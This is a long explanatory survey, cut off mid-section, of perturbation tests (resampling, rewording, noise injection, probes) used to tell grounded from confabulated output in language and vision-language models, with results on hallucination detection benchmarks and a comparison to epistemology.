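# Resistance to Perturbation as a Test of Whether Model Content Is Grounded

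## What grounding means and what a perturbation test predicts

Language models write text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Vision-language models do the same with an image as part of the input. Some of what these models write is based on a fact that recurred in the training text, a passage in the prompt, or an object in the image. They also make up statements, which are usually just as fluent and specific. A perturbation test is one proposed way to tell the two apart. A researcher disturbs the input, the random sampling of words, or the model's internal workings, then checks which statements stay the same.

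Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, asked a language model which Brazilian was vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012. It correctly answered "Marcelo Viana" every time. But its answers alone don't show whether it had learned from reports of Viana's term or had settled on a plausible Brazilian mathematician to fit the question.

Or suppose a photograph shows a cup of coffee on a wooden table, with no spoon, and a vision-language model captions it "a cup of coffee and a spoon on a wooden table". The cup came from the picture, but the spoon presumably came from the many captions in the training data that mention coffee and spoons together. Nothing in the caption shows that the two have different sources.

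### Grounded in what?

Content is grounded when it depends on a real basis for it. If a photograph shows a spoon half hidden behind a coffee cup, but a model writes "spoon" in the caption only because coffee captions usually mention one, the mention is ungrounded even though the caption is true and the image contains evidence for it. Confabulation is fluent, specific output that a model produces without a real basis for it.

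The basis may be knowledge learned in training and stored in the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), a supplied text such as a document in the prompt, or an image. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (Reynolds, 2026) distinguishes between the constraint that a model inherits from training and the "live" routes that a retrieved record or an image provides. The weights are fixed after training, so a later change in the facts cannot reach an answer through them, whereas a change to a document or image can alter the answer at once.

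Calling a statement grounded makes little sense without saying what it is grounded in. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a study of how researchers benchmark hallucination detectors, distinguishes faithfulness to a source from agreement with the facts, and notes that a statement can have either without the other. If a summary adds a politician's correct date of birth to an article that omits it, the date is not grounded in the article, though it may well be grounded in training. A misprint that the summary repeats from the article is grounded in the article but false.

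### Ungrounded does not mean false

Bertrand Russell described a person who looks at a clock at noon and sees that it reads noon, without realising that it stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* explains that the person's belief is true but isn't knowledge, because only luck made it true. A language model that fills a gap with the most likely surname or year will sometimes be right by the same kind of luck. Reynolds compares two sources of the sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead": a calibrated laboratory test, and a text-only model that produces it because figures like that suit the genre. The sentence means the same in both cases and may be true in both, but only the laboratory's version could have been corrected by the sample.

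Learned falsehoods, such as popular misconceptions, differ from fabrications because the model has a basis for them, though a bad one. There is therefore no reason to expect a perturbation test to catch them. According to *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), unbalanced training text can make a false continuation more probable than the correct one, particularly where the correct fact is rare or appears in inconsistent wording.

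The literature's terminology blurs this distinction. "Hallucination" broadly means false or unsupported output, and even "confabulation" often just means error. *ReFACT* (Wang, Preiß et al., 2025), for example, uses it for scientific text that is fluent and plausible but factually incorrect. The term comes from clinical psychology. *The Character of Confabulation* takes categories from Michael Kopelman's 1987 study of patients with Korsakoff's syndrome and Alzheimer's disease and applies them to a small reasoning model. The model refused 69% of questions with reasoning switched off, but with it on, the model attempted every question and confabulated on 66% of them. Accuracy rose from 3% to 17%, but accuracy alone doesn't show that refusals had become confabulations.

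Most experiments on detection nevertheless label answers only as correct or incorrect. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, list the rules behind several well-known detectors. A typical rule counts an answer as correct if its word overlap with a short reference answer passes a threshold, which one study set at 0.3 and others at 0.5. *Gray-Box Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Token Identities* (2026) uses a simpler rule, labeling an answer factual if it contains the reference string and a hallucination otherwise. A refusal therefore normally counts as a hallucination, and a short reference string can match by accident inside an unrelated word.

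Valjakka and colleagues also collected human judgements of factual correctness for 900 answers. Two people independently labelled 300 of these, and their agreement was strong (a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Automatic labels agreed with the human ones much less. Even the human labels record only whether an answer is true, not what it is based on.

A few designs come closer to testing what an answer is based on. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) includes questions about entities absent from the document collection, so any specific answer must be fabricated. *HACK* (2025) sorts a model's errors into those it makes because it lacks the knowledge and those it makes despite having it. In other work, results about "hallucinations" are nearly always about wrong answers, and they apply to confabulation only to the extent that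 the two overlap.

### The fragility hypothesis

Fragility is how much an output, or the model's preference for it, changes under a stated perturbation. The fragility hypothesis is that confabulated content is more fragile than grounded content when the perturbation leaves the basis of a correct answer intact.

Intuitively, a model trained on a fact in many contexts should have many ways to retrieve it, so disrupting one leaves others. If the model has not learned the fact, several answers may be almost equally probable, and a small perturbation can change which one it gives.

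Xu and colleagues tested a version of this. For each fact, they wrote about eight neighbouring questions on average, covering prerequisites, implications and related themes. They scored each fact by multiplying the model's rate of correct answers on the main question by the geometric mean of its rates on the neighbours. They kept only the facts that the model answered correctly in all 30 samples, then added other agents to the prompt that pushed a wrong answer or talked about a distracting one. Qwen2.5-32B lost 16.0 points of accuracy on the 35% of facts with the highest scores and 25.7 points on the 35% with the lowest. Three other models showed a similar gap.

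That is decent evidence that surrounding knowledge protects a fact. It is weaker evidence for the hypothesis, because the experiment compared well-supported and thinly supported answers that were all initially correct, and included no confabulations. The protection also has limits. In a pilot with 995 questions that a model had answered correctly 30 times out of 30, misleading context cut accuracy to 33.8%. On the Viana question, for example, the model switched to Jacob Palis when its supposed peers agreed on him.

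Other results count against a simple link between exposure in training and sturdiness. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) finds that models judge truth partly by a statement's surface resemblance to their training text, and that topics whose text is more predictable to the model are not necessarily more robust. *The Cost of Compression* (2026) reports that as a model was trained on more and more new facts, it began to fail paraphrased questions before direct ones, even though it had seen all of those facts in training. A model can therefore have a basis for an answer that is still fragile, and a fragility test measures how sturdy the basis is rather than whether it exists.

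### A prediction with two sides

The discussion so far assumes content-preserving perturbations, which leave the basis of a correct answer intact. Examples are rewording a question and adding slight noise to an image. An evidence-removing perturbation removes or alters that basis, for example by masking the object in a photograph or deleting the relevant sentence from a document. The prediction is then reversed, and a grounded answer should change.

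| | Content-preserving perturbation | Evidence-removing perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded content | Survives | Changes or disappears |
| Confabulated content | Changes | Survives |

Fragility counts against a statement in the left-hand column and for it in the right-hand column, because content that depended on the evidence should disappear when the evidence does.

If we brighten the coffee photograph slightly, or ask for "a description" instead of "a caption", the new caption should still mention the cup but may not mention the spoon. If we mask the cup instead, a model that was using the picture should stop mentioning it. If the model still mentions a cup, the cup was less well grounded than it looked. The spoon isn't in the picture, so masking any patch of bare table should not remove it from the caption. Under masking, then, the real object should be the more fragile one, which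 is the opposite of what we expect under slight changes. Researchers have seen this reversal in experiments with images.

If a model writes "spoon" in a caption because the image shows coffee, masking the cup may remove the word "spoon" too. The word then depends on something in the image other than a spoon. A careful test therefore has to remove the evidence for one particular object and check whether the caption still mentions that object, because a change somewhere in the caption is weak evidence of grounding.

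The prediction in the lower left cell is the least secure of the four, because invented content may not vary. Some wrong answers recur in sample after sample (self-consistent errors). The right-hand column is harder to test when the basis is training knowledge. A researcher can mask a cup in seconds, but the evidence about Viana is spread through the weights, so the researcher has to find and disable the parts of the network that carry the fact, or compare the model with one that never learned it.

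Epistemologists have long debated a similar pair of conditions. In 1981 Robert Nozick proposed the sensitivity condition, that a person knows something only if they would not believe it were it false. Ernest Sosa suggested replacing it with safety, which requires roughly that the belief be true in all nearby possible situations where the person holds it. Each condition is the contrapositive of the other, but they are not equivalent, because contraposition is invalid for statements about what would have happened, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* explains. Painting the cup out of the photograph is close to a sensitivity test. Rewording the prompt is closer to a safety test, but stricter, because a model that drops a right answer after a rewording counts as fragile. Safety does not require a belief to persist in this way. In an example from the Internet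 Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who sees a car coming believes it safely even if they might easily have been looking at a squirrel instead. Some objections to the two conditions also apply to the tests. Most epistemologists now reject sensitivity, chiefly because it implies that a man can know he has hands without knowing that he is not the handless victim of a deceiving demon. Sensitivity also gives no guidance on necessary truths, and no researcher can construct an input on which seven eights are not fifty-six. Safety is vague about which situations count as nearby, and researchers face the same question when they decide how much noise to add.

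### Reaching inside the model, and scoring the result

Some perturbations change the model's computation rather than its input. A language model processes each token through a series of layers, and at each layer it represents the token in its context as a long list of numbers. These numbers are called activations, or hidden states in many papers. A researcher can add random noise to them and let the computation continue.

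Ablation means switching off a component, such as a single neuron or an attention head (a unit that carries information from one token to another), to see what depended on it. Steering means adding a chosen direction to the activations to push the model's behaviour one way. The direction might be the average difference between the activations for true statements and those for false ones.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property, such as truth, from a model's activations. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, trained truth probes on 21 models. They then relabelled some statements that are neither true nor false as true, retrained the probes, and counted how many true statements the probes no longer accepted. They also ran a version of the test with prompts. Invented statements,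 such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates", generally caused larger losses of accepted truths than familiar fiction, such as a sentence placing Bikini Bottom in the Pacific, and with the prompts a model often stopped accepting more than half of the truths it had accepted before. This is only indirect evidence about the redundancy intuition, because the study varied the familiarity of the disturbing statements, not of the truths under test.

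A researcher can use fragility to detect errors by giving each answer a fragility score and flagging the answers above some threshold. Researchers usually measure how well such a score works with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which doesn't require choosing a threshold. The AUROC is the probability that a random wrong answer scores higher than a random correct one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose two wrong answers have fragility scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two correct answers have scores of 0.5 and 0.1. The wrong answer scores higher in three of the four possible pairs of a wrong and a correct answer, so the AUROC is 0.75.

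An AUROC below 0.5 means the score ranks cases wrongly more often than not. Even if the measurement is sound, a fragility score could do well when the test rewords a question and fall below 0.5 when the test removes the evidence. As Belikova and Rykov observe, AUROC for whole responses also doesn't show where an error lies, so a single score for the coffee caption can't single out the spoon.

### Precursors in translation and speech recognition

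The practice of disturbing an input to expose hallucination began in machine translation, where the aim was mostly to provoke hallucinations, not to check whether existing statements were grounded. *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues, 2018) used "hallucination" for translations "completely untethered from the source material" and gave a method for generating them. Provoking them was useful because translation systems seldom hallucinate on clean text, as *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (2023) notes.

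In *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) provoked hallucinations by misspelling words, capitalising them or putting a random token at the start of a sentence. A model translated one English passage about Republicans Abroad well into Chinese, but when a few letters were missing, it produced a notice about administrators' right to delete comments. The researchers compared how much each source word contributed to the good and bad translations, and used the differences to build a detector that also worked on hallucinations that occurred without deliberate changes to the source.

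*The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt, 2021) reports the most instructive result for the fragility hypothesis. They trained ten German-to-English models on different random subsets of the data to measure how much the translation of each sentence depended on that sentence having been in the training set. They then inserted a single common token at the start of each of the 100 most memorised sentences and 100 random others. This produced hallucinations for 51 of the memorised sentences and 1 of the random ones. When they used a cruder measure of memorisation, exact matches to the reference translation, the gap shrank to 8 against 4.

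Adding one token barely changes the source sentence, so this perturbation preserved its content. The outputs that failed the test had been acceptable translations, but they probably relied more on a remembered training pair than on the source sentence. If so, their fragility was a sign of thin support in the supplied text, as the redundancy intuition predicts, even though the translations were not wrong.

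Frieske and Shi (2024), in *Hallucinations in Neural Automatic Speech Recognition*, applied the method to audio. They trained some speech recognisers on recordings paired with the wrong transcripts to make them prone to hallucinate. Word error rate, the standard measure, did not reliably reveal the problem. One of these models scored 6.99% on clean test speech, slightly better than the normal model's 7.27%. Frieske and Shi also added a burst of random noise to the start of each utterance and counted fluent but unrelated transcripts with and without the noise. This helped to distinguish hallucination-prone models from sound ones with similar error rates.

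## Resampling and rephrasing the question

The easiest way to perturb a language model is to ask it the same question again. Chat systems usually choose each token partly at random, so a second answer can differ from the first. Rewording the question goes further, because it changes the text the model processes but keeps the meaning. Both perturbations preserve the question's content, so if the answer changes easily, that should count against it.

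### Scoring agreement between samples

Comparing strings is not enough, since "Marcelo Viana" and "It was Viana" are the same answer. In 2023 Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar proposed semantic entropy, which measures disagreement between meanings instead. A paper on the method appeared in *Nature* in 2024.

1. Draw several answers to one question, say ten.
2. Group them by meaning. A second model, trained to judge whether one text entails another, compares them in pairs, and two answers belong together if each entails the other. "It opened in March 1931" entails "It opened in 1931", but not the reverse, so these two go into separate groups.
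3. Compute the entropy of the groups, H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i.

Suppose we ask a model ten times when a little-known bridge opened, and it answers 1931 six times, 1934 three times and 1928 once. The entropy of the answers is H = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1), which is 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23, or about 0.90 nats (the unit of entropy with natural logarithms). Ten different years would give ln 10, or about 2.30 nats. If all ten answers are 1931, the entropy is zero even if the bridge opened in 1952, so a repeated error gets the same score as a well-learned fact.

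This version needs only the text of the answers. The original also needs the probabilities that the model assigned to the answers, which it uses to weight each group. Both versions score the question rather than a particular answer, so the bridge question scores 0.90 whether the user saw 1931 or 1928.

SelfCheckGPT, which Potsawee Manakul, Adian Liusie and Mark Gales published in 2023, applies a similar idea to longer text. It samples extra responses to the same prompt and scores each sentence of the original response by how well the extra ones agree with it. It needs only the system's output, so it works on commercial systems that provide nothing else, and the sentence scores can show which parts of a response look invented.

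Semantic entropy does reasonably well on short factual answers. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) compared it with 15 other detectors. With LLaMA-3 8B, its AUROC was 0.80 on trivia questions, 0.70 on school mathematics and 0.68 on long biographies, and the GPT-4o-mini results were within 0.04 of these. The nearest figures for SelfCheckGPT come from *SAC3* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023), which used a resampling baseline built on the same principle. With ten samples from GPT-3.5, the baseline's AUROC was 0.74 and 0.71 on two sets of open questions.

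Both methods are now mostly baselines for newer ones. In the comparison by Kang and colleagues, two detectors that learn from labelled answers reached 0.85 and 0.86 on the trivia questions with LLaMA-3 8B. One of them is a probe that needs only a single answer. A later version of semantic entropy also takes less compute because it uses a probe trained to predict the entropy score from the model's activations, instead of drawing ten answers every time. None of the 16 methods did well on the biographies, where the best reached 0.70 with LLaMA-3 8B and 0.72 with GPT-4o-mini.

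### What resampling leaves alone

Resampling is a weak perturbation. It changes the random draw but leaves the model and the question alone, so the model computes the same probabilities for its first token every time. More samples give a better estimate of those probabilities, but they provide no information about where the probabilities came from. If a model gives an invented surname a probability of 99%, ten samples will all repeat it about nine times out of ten. (Some newer methods add noise to the model's activations while sampling, which disturbs the computation as well.)

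Resampling can also make a correct answer look wrong. Zhang and colleagues describe a question about US senators that ChatGPT answered correctly at temperature zero, where the model always takes the most probable token. At a higher temperature, which allows more random variation, it gave several wrong answers. A detector that compares these samples with the original would flag the correct answer. Samples can also differ because a question has many right answers. If we ask for the name of a Brazilian mathematician, ten different names would have an entropy of 2.30 nats even if all were correct.

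### Errors that repeat

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied cases where all of a model's samples agree on something false. They took the model's answer at temperature zero and drew 15 more at a temperature of 0.5. They classed a wrong first answer as a self-consistent error if all 16 answers entailed one another, and as an inconsistent error otherwise.

They counted inconsistent and self-consistent errors on trivia and science questions for nine models, from Llama 3.2 1B to Qwen2.5 72B. Inconsistent errors fell sharply as model size increased. Self-consistent errors stayed about as frequent or rose slightly, so they made up a growing share of the remaining errors. If this continues, resampling will become less useful as models improve.

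The exact count depends on the temperature, though. Lowering it from 1 to 0.5 squares each token's probability and rescales the results to sum to 1. If a model gives a one-token answer 90% of the time at temperature 1, with a single alternative at 10%, it gives that answer 98.8% of the time at 0.5. The probability that 15 samples all repeat the answer rises from 21% to 83%. Some errors labeled self-consistent are probably answers to which the model assigned less probability than the label suggests.

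Tan and colleagues then tested four families of detector on four models and two datasets. They made separate test sets for the two kinds of error, each with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The ranges below are AUROCs across the eight combinations of model and dataset.

| Detector | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Average token probability | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
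| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Probe trained on the other dataset | 0.69–0.79 | 0.86–0.92 |
| Probe trained on the same dataset | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |
| Same-dataset probe plus a second model's probe | 0.81–0.93 | 0.89–0.98 |

The top row follows almost directly from the definition. The researchers selected these errors because the samples agreed, so their entropy is near zero. Correct answers sometimes vary a little, which gives them higher entropy than the errors, so the AUROC can fall below 0.5. The rows for probes are more informative, because the definition doesn't imply that probes would do worse. They also did worse, which suggests that a self-consistent error resembles a correct answer inside the model as well as in its output.

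It is less clear that these errors are confabulations. Tan and colleagues leave their cause open and mention misconceptions in the training data as one possibility. Learned misconceptions don't count against the fragility hypothesis, but other repeated errors may be inventions that are very probable given the question, and those do. Agreement between samples can't distinguish the two, which is one reason *HACK* classifies errors by the model's knowledge as well as its certainty.

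Tan and colleagues propose consulting a second model, because different models often make different self-consistent errors. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made such an error, only 9.6% led Llama 3.1 70B to make the same error consistently. The method feeds the first model's answer to a second model, trains a probe on the second model's activations, and takes a weighted average of this probe's score and that of the probe on the first model. This improved detection of self-consistent errors for every model and dataset, and it needs only one pass through the second model.

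For Qwen2.5-7B's answers to science questions, a probe on that model alone had an AUROC of 0.825. Adding Llama 3.1 70B as a second model raised it to 0.879, with 85% of the weight on the larger model. When the second model was Qwen2.5-72B, the best weight on it was 100%, so the probe on the model that wrote the answer contributed nothing. This looks more like checking the answer against a better-informed source than testing its fragility. A small second model, Llama 3.2 3B, helped less, raising the AUROC to 0.845.

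### Errors that build on earlier errors

In a long response, an invented claim becomes part of the text from which the model continues. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) had Qwen3 models write long factual responses and used Claude with web search to label each claim as supported or unsupported. In responses that contained both kinds, the 8B model's next claim was unsupported 50% of the time after an unsupported claim and 29% of the time after a supported one. For the 0.6B model, the figures were 80% and 74%. The larger model made fewer errors, but an error raised its risk of another by 21 percentage points, compared with 6 for the smaller model.

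Chakrabarti explains this by comparing the model with a larger one, called the oracle. For each possible next token x, let δ(x) = ln p_M(x) − ln p_O(x), where p_M and p_O are the probabilities from the model and the oracle. The average of δ, weighted by the model's own probabilities, is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The average of δ² splits exactly into two terms:

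E[δ²] = KL(p_M ‖ p_O)² + Var(δ)

The paper calls the variance "risk". It depends on the oracle's probability for every token the model might choose, so nobody can compute it from the model alone. At the first unsupported claim, the model's entropy over the next token and the spread of δ both jump. The jump in entropy halves within one token, while the spread takes 3.4 to 4.6 tokens to fall by half. The model is soon confident about its next token again, even though it is continuing from a premise the oracle would not have chosen.

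An intervention supports the causal part of this account. At tokens where the two models diverged strongly, Chakrabarti altered the model's probabilities to reduce the variance of δ without changing its average. The rate of unsupported claims in the rest of the response fell by 35–74% across six models. These figures use the best setting for each model, chosen afterwards, and the procedure needs the oracle running alongside. They are therefore closer to an upper limit than to what a user could expect.

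If the model's uncertainty fades after the first error, semantic entropy should be a weaker signal of the errors that follow. Chakrabarti scored each claim by taking 25 other responses to the same prompt, classing each as entailing, contradicting or neutral towards the claim, and computing the entropy over those three groups. In four Qwen3 models, from 0.6B to 8B, average entropy was 28–34% lower on unsupported claims that directly followed another unsupported claim than on the first in a run. In the 8B model, it fell from 0.255 to 0.167 nats. The later claims were also far more numerous, 10,900 against 2,858.

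Semantic entropy therefore seems weakest where most of the errors are, but there are two reasons for caution. First, the comparison covers only unsupported claims. If supported claims late in a response also score lower, the detector might still rank claims about as well, and we can't tell without an AUROC. Second, the lower scores may result from how the method treats neutral responses. The 25 responses were generated from the prompt alone, so few would contain the same first fabricated claim, and most would be neutral on a detail that depends on it. If all 25 are neutral, the entropy is zero even though none of them confirms the claim. A score that treated missing support as a warning would flag the same claim.

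### Changing the prompt but not the question

Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, tested models on multiple-choice questions, varying the prompts in ways that shouldn't matter. They took the model's most probable option as its answer, without random sampling, so any change in the answer came from the prompt. On Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, they shuffled the answer options in 20 ways. Llama2-13B-Chat's accuracy averaged 34.8%, with a standard deviation of only 0.4 points, but the model changed its answer to 61% of the questions at least once. They use the term "prompt multiplicity" for prompts that have about the same accuracy but produce different answers to individual questions.

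Five of the six models in Ganesh and colleagues' main comparison changed their answers on 50–61% of the Med-HALT questions. The sixth, Llama3-8B-Instruct, changed 31%. On Wiki-FACTOR, which tests facts from Wikipedia, the researchers used ten automatic paraphrases instead, and the models changed 37–47% of their answers. The researchers did not check that every paraphrase kept the meaning, so some of those changes may be legitimate.

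These percentages make models look more erratic than they are, because a single different answer in 20 counts as a change. The researchers also measure the probability that two randomly chosen prompts lead to the same answer, and they call a question prompt-sensitive if this is below 0.8. If a model chooses one option under 18 orderings and another under the remaining two, the probability is just above 0.8, so the question counts as stable on this measure but as changed on the first.

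On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of popular misconceptions, most errors persisted when the prompt changed. Llama3-8B-Instruct consistently chose Rosa Parks as the first person in the US civil rights movement to refuse to give up a bus seat to a white passenger, although Claudette Colvin had done so nine months earlier. Many texts tell the story that way, so this looks like a learned falsehood. On Med-HALT, far more of the answers varied, and the same model often switched between numerical values, which looks more like guessing. Both results are roughly what the fragility hypothesis predicts, though Ganesh and colleagues deliberately avoid conclusions about what the models know.

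Correct answers changed too, but many of them were probably lucky guesses, since guessing among four or five options is right 20–25% of the time and the six models scored only 28–35% on Med-HALT. The changes therefore don't necessarily show that real knowledge was fragile. A grounding test should flag lucky guesses, even though a benchmark that labels answers by correctness will count these flags as false alarms.

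A single benchmark score also doesn't show how harmful an error is likely to be. Llama3-8B and its instruction-tuned version both gave a wrong answer to a question about treating a pregnant woman who may have Lyme disease. Llama3-8B changed its answer when the order of the options changed, but the instruction-tuned version kept choosing tetracycline, which carries known risks in pregnancy. A user who asked it again would only have become more confident in that answer.

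Ganesh and colleagues conclude that hallucination detectors detect consistency, not correctness. They computed four detection scores for 16 models on three benchmarks. For each score and benchmark, they tested whether the models' average scores differed reliably between correct and incorrect answers, and between prompt-sensitive and stable answers. Eleven of the 12 tests for consistency were significant at the 5% level, but so were six of the 12 tests for correctness.

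The conclusion is therefore too strong as worded. The scores followed consistency more closely than correctness, but they did vary with correctness to some extent. Comparing averages also shows little about how well a score would sort individual answers, as the researchers acknowledge. None of the four scores used resampling. SelfCheck, though named after SelfCheckGPT, asks the model whether its statement is correct and records the probability of "Yes".

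When a system looks up documents before answering, rewording the question can also change the evidence it uses. Ganesh and colleagues added a retriever that matches words in the prompt to words in Wikipedia. Accuracy improved, but many errors that had been stable became variable because different wordings retrieved different documents. A well-grounded answer might change because the evidence did, and a tester who doesn't hold the documents fixed could mistake that for confabulation.

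### Cross-checking reworded questions

Zhang and colleagues designed SAC3 to catch errors that resampling misses. When they asked GPT-3.5 "Is 3691 a prime number?", it answered no and gave 7 and 13 as factors. It also answered no in two further samples. But when they asked "Is the number 3691 prime?" or whether the number's only factors are one and itself, the model correctly answered yes.

SAC3 automates the rephrasing of questions. The model writes ten rewordings of the question, and a second prompt removes any that changed the meaning. The model answers the rest, and another prompt compares each pair of question and answer with the original pair. The comparison includes the questions because "no" to one wording can mean the same as "yes" to another. The score is the share of pairs that disagree with the original.

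On 500 questions about prime numbers, rewording raised the AUROC from 0.66 to 0.99, and on 500 about US senators, from 0.56 to 0.997. Neither figure means much, because the wrong answers could be identified from the yes or no alone. Every number in the first set was prime, so the right answer was always yes, and the researchers supplied the wrong answers from a template that always began with no. A rule that flagged every "no" would have scored perfectly. The right answer to every senator question was no, so flagging every "yes" would have worked there.

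The open questions, whose answers GPT-3.5 wrote and people checked, are a fairer test. Rewording the questions raised the AUROC from 0.74 to 0.81 on HotpotQA, where questions combine several facts, and from 0.71 to 0.77 on Natural Questions, which come from Google searches. Most of the benefit came from the first five rewordings. Putting the reworded questions to a second model, Guanaco-33B, gave 0.88 on HotpotQA but only 0.73 on Natural Questions, so a second model helps only if it is good at the questions.

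Rewording does not always outperform resampling. Kang and colleagues tested Self-Detection, which paraphrases each question five times and computes entropy over the groups of answers. With LLaMA-3 8B, its AUROC was slightly below that of semantic entropy on trivia (0.78 against 0.80) and much lower on mathematics (0.56 against 0.70). With GPT-4o-mini, the two methods were level on mathematics at about 0.74. Rewording probably exposes some errors that resampling misses, but good paraphrases are hard to produce and poor ones add noise.

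The prime number example also shows that detection depends heavily on what the detector compares. The "no" stayed the same across the repeated samples, but one sample gave the invented factors as 7 and 19 instead of 7 and 13. The model had already written "no" when it produced the factors, so this error built on an earlier one. A detector that checked each claim separately could have caught the change without rewording the question.

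### True statements that fail the test

Grounded content should also survive superficial changes to a statement, and *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* tested this in ten models. The researchers added typos or stray punctuation to true and false statements, inverted the word order to imitate Yoda, negated them, or translated them into French and Spanish. They then measured how well three methods could still separate the true statements from the false ones. Two were probes on the model's activations, and the third asked the model whether the statement was true.

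They trained new probes on each altered set, so a drop in performance could not come from testing an old probe on unfamiliar text. With Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, all three methods had an AUROC of at least 0.96 on simple original statements. Performance fell as typos and changes to punctuation and word order made the text less predictable to the model. Translation lowered performance more than its effect on predictability would suggest. Negation, however, did not lower the performance of the more flexible of the two probes.

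The decline seems to extend beyond facts that the model had barely learned. When the researchers repeated the analysis on exam questions that the model answered correctly in their original form, the probes started from a higher AUROC but lost accuracy at nearly the same rate as on the full set. Larger models were not reliably more robust either. With the flexible probe, Llama 3.1 70B had the steepest decline of any model, although asking the model directly became slightly more robust with size.

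This is a serious problem for a detector that reads truth from activations, because a typing error could make a known fact look doubtful. It matters less for a detector that compares answers, because a weaker truth signal in the activations doesn't show that the model would answer a misspelt question wrongly. The alterations are also harsher than most rewording. The researchers did not test natural paraphrases, because it is hard to generate ones that keep the meaning but are still unfamiliar to the model.

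## Adding noise to embeddings and activations

A researcher who adds random noise can choose how large the disturbance is and where it enters the network. The noise usually goes into the embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent the prompt's tokens before the first layer), the activations of later layers, or the weights. Resampling doesn't change the model's computation, and rewording the prompt changes it by an amount that is hard to measure.

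Noise also has the drawback that a noisy embedding corresponds to no text, so a person can't check that the question's meaning is unchanged, as they can by reading a paraphrase. Slight noise probably preserves the question's content and overwhelming noise destroys it, but it is hard to tell how much noise is too much.

### Sampling plausible models

In *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Noise Injection*, Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2025) argue that ordinary sampling misses part of a model's uncertainty. Training produces one setting of the weights, but many other settings would have fitted the training text about as well. If models with these different weights give different answers to a question, the training text did not determine the answer, even if the trained model is confident in its own.

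Bayesian statistics expresses this as an average over models:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

Here x is the question, y is an answer, D is the training data and w is a setting of the weights. The posterior, p(w | D), is how plausible each setting is given the data. Ordinary sampling uses a single w. Nobody can compute the posterior for a model with billions of weights, so Liu and colleagues use random noise around the trained values instead.

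Suppose a model gives 1931 a probability of 95% as the year a little-known bridge opened, and 1934 the other 5%. The entropy is 0.20 nats. We then perturb the weights four times, and the perturbed models give 1931 probabilities of 95%, 95%, 40% and 30%. The average is 65%, which raises the entropy to 0.65 nats. For a famous bridge that also starts at 95%, all four might stay there, leaving the entropy at 0.20. Ordinary sampling would give both bridges the same score, but adding noise would distinguish them, as the redundancy intuition predicts.

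In practice it is simpler to add noise to activations than to weights. If part of a layer computes Wx + b from its input x, adding noise E to the weights W gives

(W + E)x + b = Wx + (b + Ex)

so the noise acts as a shift in the output. Liu and colleagues therefore add noise to the activations of the MLPs, the parts of each layer that process every token separately. The two are not quite the same. The shift Ex depends on the input, so a real change in the weights would move some tokens more than others, and ignoring this takes a simplifying assumption.

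The method needs no training, and its steps are close to those of semantic entropy:

1. Draw some random noise.
2. Generate an answer with the noise added to the MLP activations in a chosen set of layers, still picking tokens partly at random.
3. Repeat with new noise until there are several answers.
4. Compute the entropy of the answers, and flag the question if it is high.

With Llama-2-7B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, adding noise raised the AUROC from 0.716 to 0.761. The entropy from noise and the entropy from ordinary sampling had a correlation of 0.58, so each accounts for only about a third of the variation in the other (0.58² ≈ 0.34). Noise seems to capture something that sampling misses.

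Adding noise improves error detection much less on factual questions. Liu and colleagues tested six models on three datasets, and the gains in AUROC on TriviaQA ranged from 0.0002 to 0.019. TriviaQA is the more relevant test of the fragility hypothesis, because answering each question depends on a fact that the model may or may not have learned. Errors on GSM8K often come from a slip in one of a series of steps, and noise can change any of them.

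Ordinary sampling may already expose most of the trivia errors that noise can. Noise may also be a poor substitute for sampling from the posterior, because models trained on different text, or on the same text in a different order, differ in systematic ways that random shifts in a few layers don't reproduce. Comparing separate models would probably be more informative, since Tan and colleagues found that they seldom share self-consistent errors. But those models also differ in size and design, so they aren't samples from one posterior.

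Even with a perfect posterior, the test would miss some confabulations, because if the wording of a question makes one Brazilian mathematician the obvious guess, every plausible model may make that guess. The Bayesian argument also can't be used to set the size of the noise, because it depends on a posterior that nobody can compute. Too little noise gives the same results as ordinary sampling, and too much disrupts correct answers as well.

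### Looking for sharp curvature

Noise injection exposes an error only if the noise changes the answer. In *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026) define a stubborn hallucination as a wrong answer for which slight noise in the embeddings barely changes the model's output probabilities, as measured by KL divergence. Well-learned facts meet the same condition, so adding slight noise and watching the answer cannot distinguish the two. Liew and colleagues look at the model's gradients instead.

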